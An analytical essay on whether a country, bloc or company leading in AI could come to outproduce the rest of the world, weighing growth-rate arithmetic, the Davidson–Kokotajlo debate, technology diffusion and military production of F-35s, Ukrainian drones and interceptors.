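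A bare majority is worth less than it sounds. Davidson's charts use a curve on which the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. That is the n = 1 case, the fast end of the range that he and Hadshar chose for robots. Suppose that two blocs start together and share nothing. Before the larger one produces 90% of world output, its economy has to grow by the following amounts:

| Larger bloc's share at the start | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
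|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 36-fold | 3,800-fold | 440,000-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold | 36-fold | 240-fold |

With n = 3, a bloc that starts with 55% of world output has only about 70% after a hundredfold expansion. If the first doubling took a year, the bloc would be doubling its output every three or four weeks by the time it reached 90%. If growth levelled off before then, the smaller bloc would remain a serious competitor. A country therefore needs either a large majority or a head start.

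Davidson thinks the country leading in AI could come to produce a large majority of world output. He cites Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. That figure works if the factor of eight applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total. Applying it to the American share of 25% would give an impossible 200%. Britain is a weak precedent because it started from a tiny share, took generations to rise and never came close to producing half of the world's output.

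No country makes everything it needs. Chip production depends on firms in several countries, and Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what remained. He thinks the leader might accept the loss, or threaten to end trade to get better terms. He calls the loss small if output doubles every year or every week. He is right at those speeds, since recovering from a threefold fall takes 1.6 doublings. But if output doubled every four years, recovery would take more than six years, which few governments could survive.

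### Why technology might spread anyway

Davidson finds one objection to his argument fairly convincing, that followers can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. He cites the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1, which built on American training methods, and thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. A robot's design is harder to keep secret than an AI model's, because a buyer can take the robot apart.

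Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. AI that can plan and design is worth most when it has workers, machines and materials to direct, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to teach German workers to make advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that make the United States richer, while Chinese AI companies competed for the same customers.

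He therefore thinks that a country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also try.

Members of a winning bloc might also fear being left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together. In his view, a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any breakaway.

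He also considers space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space.

The least likely case in the essay is that a single company overtakes the rest of the world. Suppose an AI company with a monopoly on the best AI owned $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before rivals caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double about once a month to overtake it. Binder's range of doubling times for stripped-down factories that use known methods is four to eight months, which would turn the $1 trillion into only $2 trillion to $5 trillion. Davidson called the idea unlikely but "strikingly plausible". He later thought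 it somewhat more plausible, since the company would have better AI by the time the race in physical capital began.

### A small country with a head start

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson underrates head starts. In a discussion of the essay, he argued that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world if it were far enough ahead in AI and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thought a lead of years would definitely be enough, and a lead of months might be.

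His main argument is that people copy technology at human speed. If the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere still need months to take apart a new product and learn how to make it, and by then it is obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would do the sensitive work and no employee could leak it.

Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. They agreed that it mattered how far behind the followers' AI was. Davidson estimated that at AI 2027 speeds, a six-month lead could be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. He accepted that Germany, with AI six months behind, might copy too slowly to keep up.

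But he expects AI progress from better software alone to run out after a while. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and if the industrial phase still had years to go, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo agreed that followers could catch up or nearly catch up in that case, but he expects the two phases to overlap, so that the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by the time rivals had comparable AI.

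The disagreement is therefore about how fast the first few doublings of output would be. Israel produces about 0.5% of world output. To match the rest of the world's combined output within a one-year head start, it would have to double its own every seven weeks, even if no other country grew. The United States, starting from 25%, would have to double every seven and a half months, or in under four months with a six-month lead. Binder's doubling time of four to eight months applies only after a transition of several years. On those figures, an AI lead of a few months would not let even the United States outproduce the rest of the world, and Kokotajlo's case for a small country depends on new technology that copies itself far faster than any existing factory could.

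They also disagreed about who would profit. Davidson pointed out that Germany can tax foreign companies operating on its soil. He added that firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, could hold out for a large share or wait a few months and work with the second-placed country. Kokotajlo replied that a leader with superintelligence could buy off ASML's suppliers or outmanoeuvre its board. He compared foreign-owned robot factories to the mines and plantations that European empires built abroad, which did not make the host countries equal partners. Davidson agreed that the comparison was chilling.

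### The White House and a second Great Divergence

The American government has raised a milder version of the same question. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a January White House paper by the Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI might cause a second Great Divergence. Historians use that term for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest.

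The paper collects forecasts of how much AI will add to GDP, most of them over about ten years. They range from about 1% to 45%, and Goldman Sachs forecasts 7%. Even a 45% gain would not change the order of countries much. If AI raised American output by 45% and no other country's, the American share of the world economy would rise from about 25% to 33%. With a 7% gain, it would reach 26%.

One very different estimate in the paper comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated in 2001 that the economy would grow by at least 45% a year if machines could do every human task. A country growing that fast while others did not grow would pass half of world output in three years. But the Council of Economic Advisers put AI of that kind outside the paper's scope, which excludes the only case in the paper's table that could give one country the majority Davidson has in mind.

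The paper's evidence on the present race is mostly about investment. Private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI from 2013 to 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the European Union. The paper also describes a policy of seeking "global dominance through technology exports". If Davidson is right, exports would make the United States richer but also help other countries keep up.

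### Stocks and yearly output

A lead in production takes time to become a lead in weapons, because countries fight with what they have already built. The delay depends on the weapon. Armies use up small drones almost as fast as factories make them, so yearly output matters most. Fighters and submarines last decades, so one year's production changes the stock only a little.

American and allied air forces are buying more F-35s than any other fighter. More than 1,375 are in service, and Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon have agreed on a rate of 156 a year, according to *Lockheed, Pentagon in 10-Year Deal for F-35s* (Brooks, 2026). At that rate, each year's production adds about 11% to the fleet, and cumulative output takes nearly nine years to double. *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the agreement covers at least 850 jets for American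 forces over ten years, if Congress approves and funds it.

F-35 deliveries in 2025 probably overstate how many jets were built that year. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026) reports 191 deliveries, but about 35 of them were probably finished jets from storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Deliveries Soared to New Record in 2025*.

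If a country doubled F-35 production to 312 a year while a rival with an equal fleet stayed at 156, its fleet would be only 18% larger than the rival's after two years. Even with a tenfold increase in production, its fleet would take two years to become 2.7 times as large as the rival's.

Ukraine's drones are at the other extreme. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) puts production at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. Production in 2026 has exceeded the planned 7 million. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) puts the year's production of FPV drones alone, which pilots steer through an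 onboard camera, at 8 to 9 million.

These figures come from officials and others with an interest in reporting large numbers, and they don't all count the same drones, but delivery records suggest that the scale is about right. *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the defence ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the agency's drone deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period of 2025, which is an increase of about 270%, not the 370% in the title. If FPV deliveries stayed at 3.7 times the 2025 level all year, the agency would supply nearly 9 million in 2026.

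If Ukraine makes 9 million drones in 2026, it will have made about 16 million since the start of 2023, and its cumulative output will have doubled more than four times in three years.

### What a higher learning rate would be worth

The same improvement in learning therefore pays off at very different speeds. The table below assumes that AI raises the learning rate for each weapon from 20% to 30% and that yearly output then stays constant. The submarine row uses the earlier example of a class with 25 boats built and 1.1 delivered a year:

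| Weapon | Made so far | Made per year | Time for the next doubling | Extra saving after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack submarine | 25 | 1.1 | 23 years | 4% |
| F-35 | 1,375 | 156 | 8.8 years | 8% |
| Ukrainian drones, 2026 rate | 16 million | 9 million | 1.8 years | 23% |
| Ukrainian drones, Zelensky's target | 16 million | 20 million | 10 months | 32% |

On the steeper curve, the same budget would buy about 14 more F-35s a year after five years, or 2.6 million more drones at the 2026 rate. Saving 20% on each F-35 this way would take about 19 years, compared with about four for drones.

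Complex weapons have more to gain from level shifts. AI that checked designs before construction or caught faulty parts earlier could cut the cost of the next submarine. Lower costs would not necessarily lead to more weapons, though. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that F-35s delivered in 2024 arrived an average of 238 days late, and that the Pentagon plans to increase production until 2032 even though contractors can't keep up with the current schedule. According to Lockheed Martin, the price per jet rose again in the latest large contract, but by less than inflation.

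Repairing existing fighters may be the quickest way to get more usable ones. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) found that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. If those rates apply to all 1,375 aircraft, returning to 67% would make about 316 more of them ready at any time. Adding that many ready aircraft by building new jets, at today's readiness rate, would take more than four and a half years of production. AI could help without new factories by predicting faults and sending spare parts where crews need them.

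### Comparing countries

The country that leads in AI may not be the one with the most factories. China's factories add well over one and a half times as much value as America's. China also builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, while American yards build almost none. In the first half of 2026, China accounted for nearly four-fifths of the humanoid robots shipped.

A one-time gain from AI multiplies whatever capacity a country already has. Davidson and Hadshar's low-end inputs imply a 2.7-fold gain in physical output. American factories would overtake China's if only the United States had this gain, but once both countries had it, China would lead again by a larger absolute margin than before. An American lead would therefore depend on how long the United States could keep its AI advantage, or on how much new capacity it built in the meantime. Davidson similarly says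 that China could pass half of world output if it led in AI, especially if developing superintelligence requires a large industrial build-up.

The United States starts from a low base in small drones. Euromaidan Press cites a Bloomberg figure of about 100,000 combat drones a year, roughly a ninetieth of Ukraine's 2026 output. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) counts more than 160 companies making FPV drones, with a combined capacity of over 8 million a year. It values the capacity of the country's whole defence industry at $55 billion, 55 times the level at the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022. The industry's capacity therefore doubled about every eight months for four years, slightly faster than American aircraft production did during the Second World War.

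However, factories don't always produce as much as they can. Ukraine's forces received only 3 million FPV drones in 2025, while its factories were soon able to make 8 million, so money and parts probably limited supply more than factory space did. A country that used AI to build more drone factories could face the same limits.

Munitions such as interceptor missiles fall between drones and fighters, since armies use them up quickly but making them requires specialised plants. Lockheed Martin has a $35 billion contract to speed up production of interceptors for THAAD, an American missile-defence system. It is spending $8 billion to $9 billion through 2030 to modernise more than 20 plants, so much of the extra output will probably arrive near the end of the decade.

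Merchant shipbuilding capacity is not a direct measure of naval strength, because warships need weapons, sensors and nuclear or other specialised engines that merchant yards don't install. But the Liberty programme shows how much a country can do with yards that build simple hulls in large numbers. In a long war, China could replace lost cargo ships much faster than the United States could, and probably simple warships as well.

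### Would a war last long enough?

New factories matter only if the war is still going when they open. Suppose that a country enters a war with 1,200 interceptors and makes 100 a month. It orders new plants on the first day, and they triple its output when they open. The total number it can fire is:

| Length of war | No new plants | Plants open after 18 months | Plants open after 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
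| 6 months | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 years | 3,600 | 4,800 | 6,600 |
| 4 years | 6,000 | 12,000 | 13,800 |

Faster construction helps most in wars of medium length. AI that halved the time needed to build plants would make no difference in a six-month war. It would add 38% to total output in a two-year war but only 15% in a four-year war, because by the end of the longer war even the slower plants would have been running for a long time.

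Past wars have varied in length. The Arab–Israeli war of 1973 lasted less than three weeks, while the full-scale war in Ukraine has lasted almost five years, long enough for drones, at first a small part of the fighting, to number millions a year. Even there, production took time to build up. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute, reports that Ukraine's drone makers lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion, partly because they had no experience of large-scale production. In 2023 they made a profit of more than 4.6 billion.

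A country that expects a war can start early, as Britain did with its aircraft factories, so much of the military value of faster production may lie in the years before a war. A government could wait longer before paying for plants it might not need, or prepare on a larger scale after the first warning. Faster production could also make a short war more attractive to a country that expected to be outproduced in a long one, because its best chance would be to win before its enemy's new plants opened.

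### How rivals might react

The same reasoning applies in peacetime. In the n = 3 example, the leader is twice as large as its rival after one year and ten times as large after four. A rival that expected this would have much more to gain from acting in the first year than in the fourth. It would also have some warning, because mines, power stations and new factories are visible from satellites, unlike a better AI model. If Binder is right that the first doubling takes several years, the leader would spend most of that time building visibly while only slightly stronger than its rivals.

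Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, and Kokotajlo's case assumes that nobody attacks the leader or cuts off its trade. Both assumptions are doubtful for an expansion that depends on imports. A blockade of reducers or chip-making machines could slow the leader for years without any fighting, and sabotage would be easier to deny than a blockade. Kokotajlo expects the leader to use its early advantage to slow its rivals first, perhaps with new weapons or political manoeuvres that its AI had devised.

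A leader could also try to win its rivals' consent by selling them its robots or sharing the profits. That would make an attack less likely, but it would spread the technology and shrink the lead.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that Davidson had overlooked nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both could do it terrible damage. As long as a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, he argued, a larger economy gives its enemy little power over it.

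Davidson agreed that this was a gap in the essay. He replied that a country with an enormous economic lead would also have an enormous technological one, and might eventually be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces or protect itself against them. That may be true at the end of an industrial explosion, but during the first few doublings the leader would have no such protection. A nuclear-armed rival that feared it would therefore have a reason to make its threats early, while they still worked.
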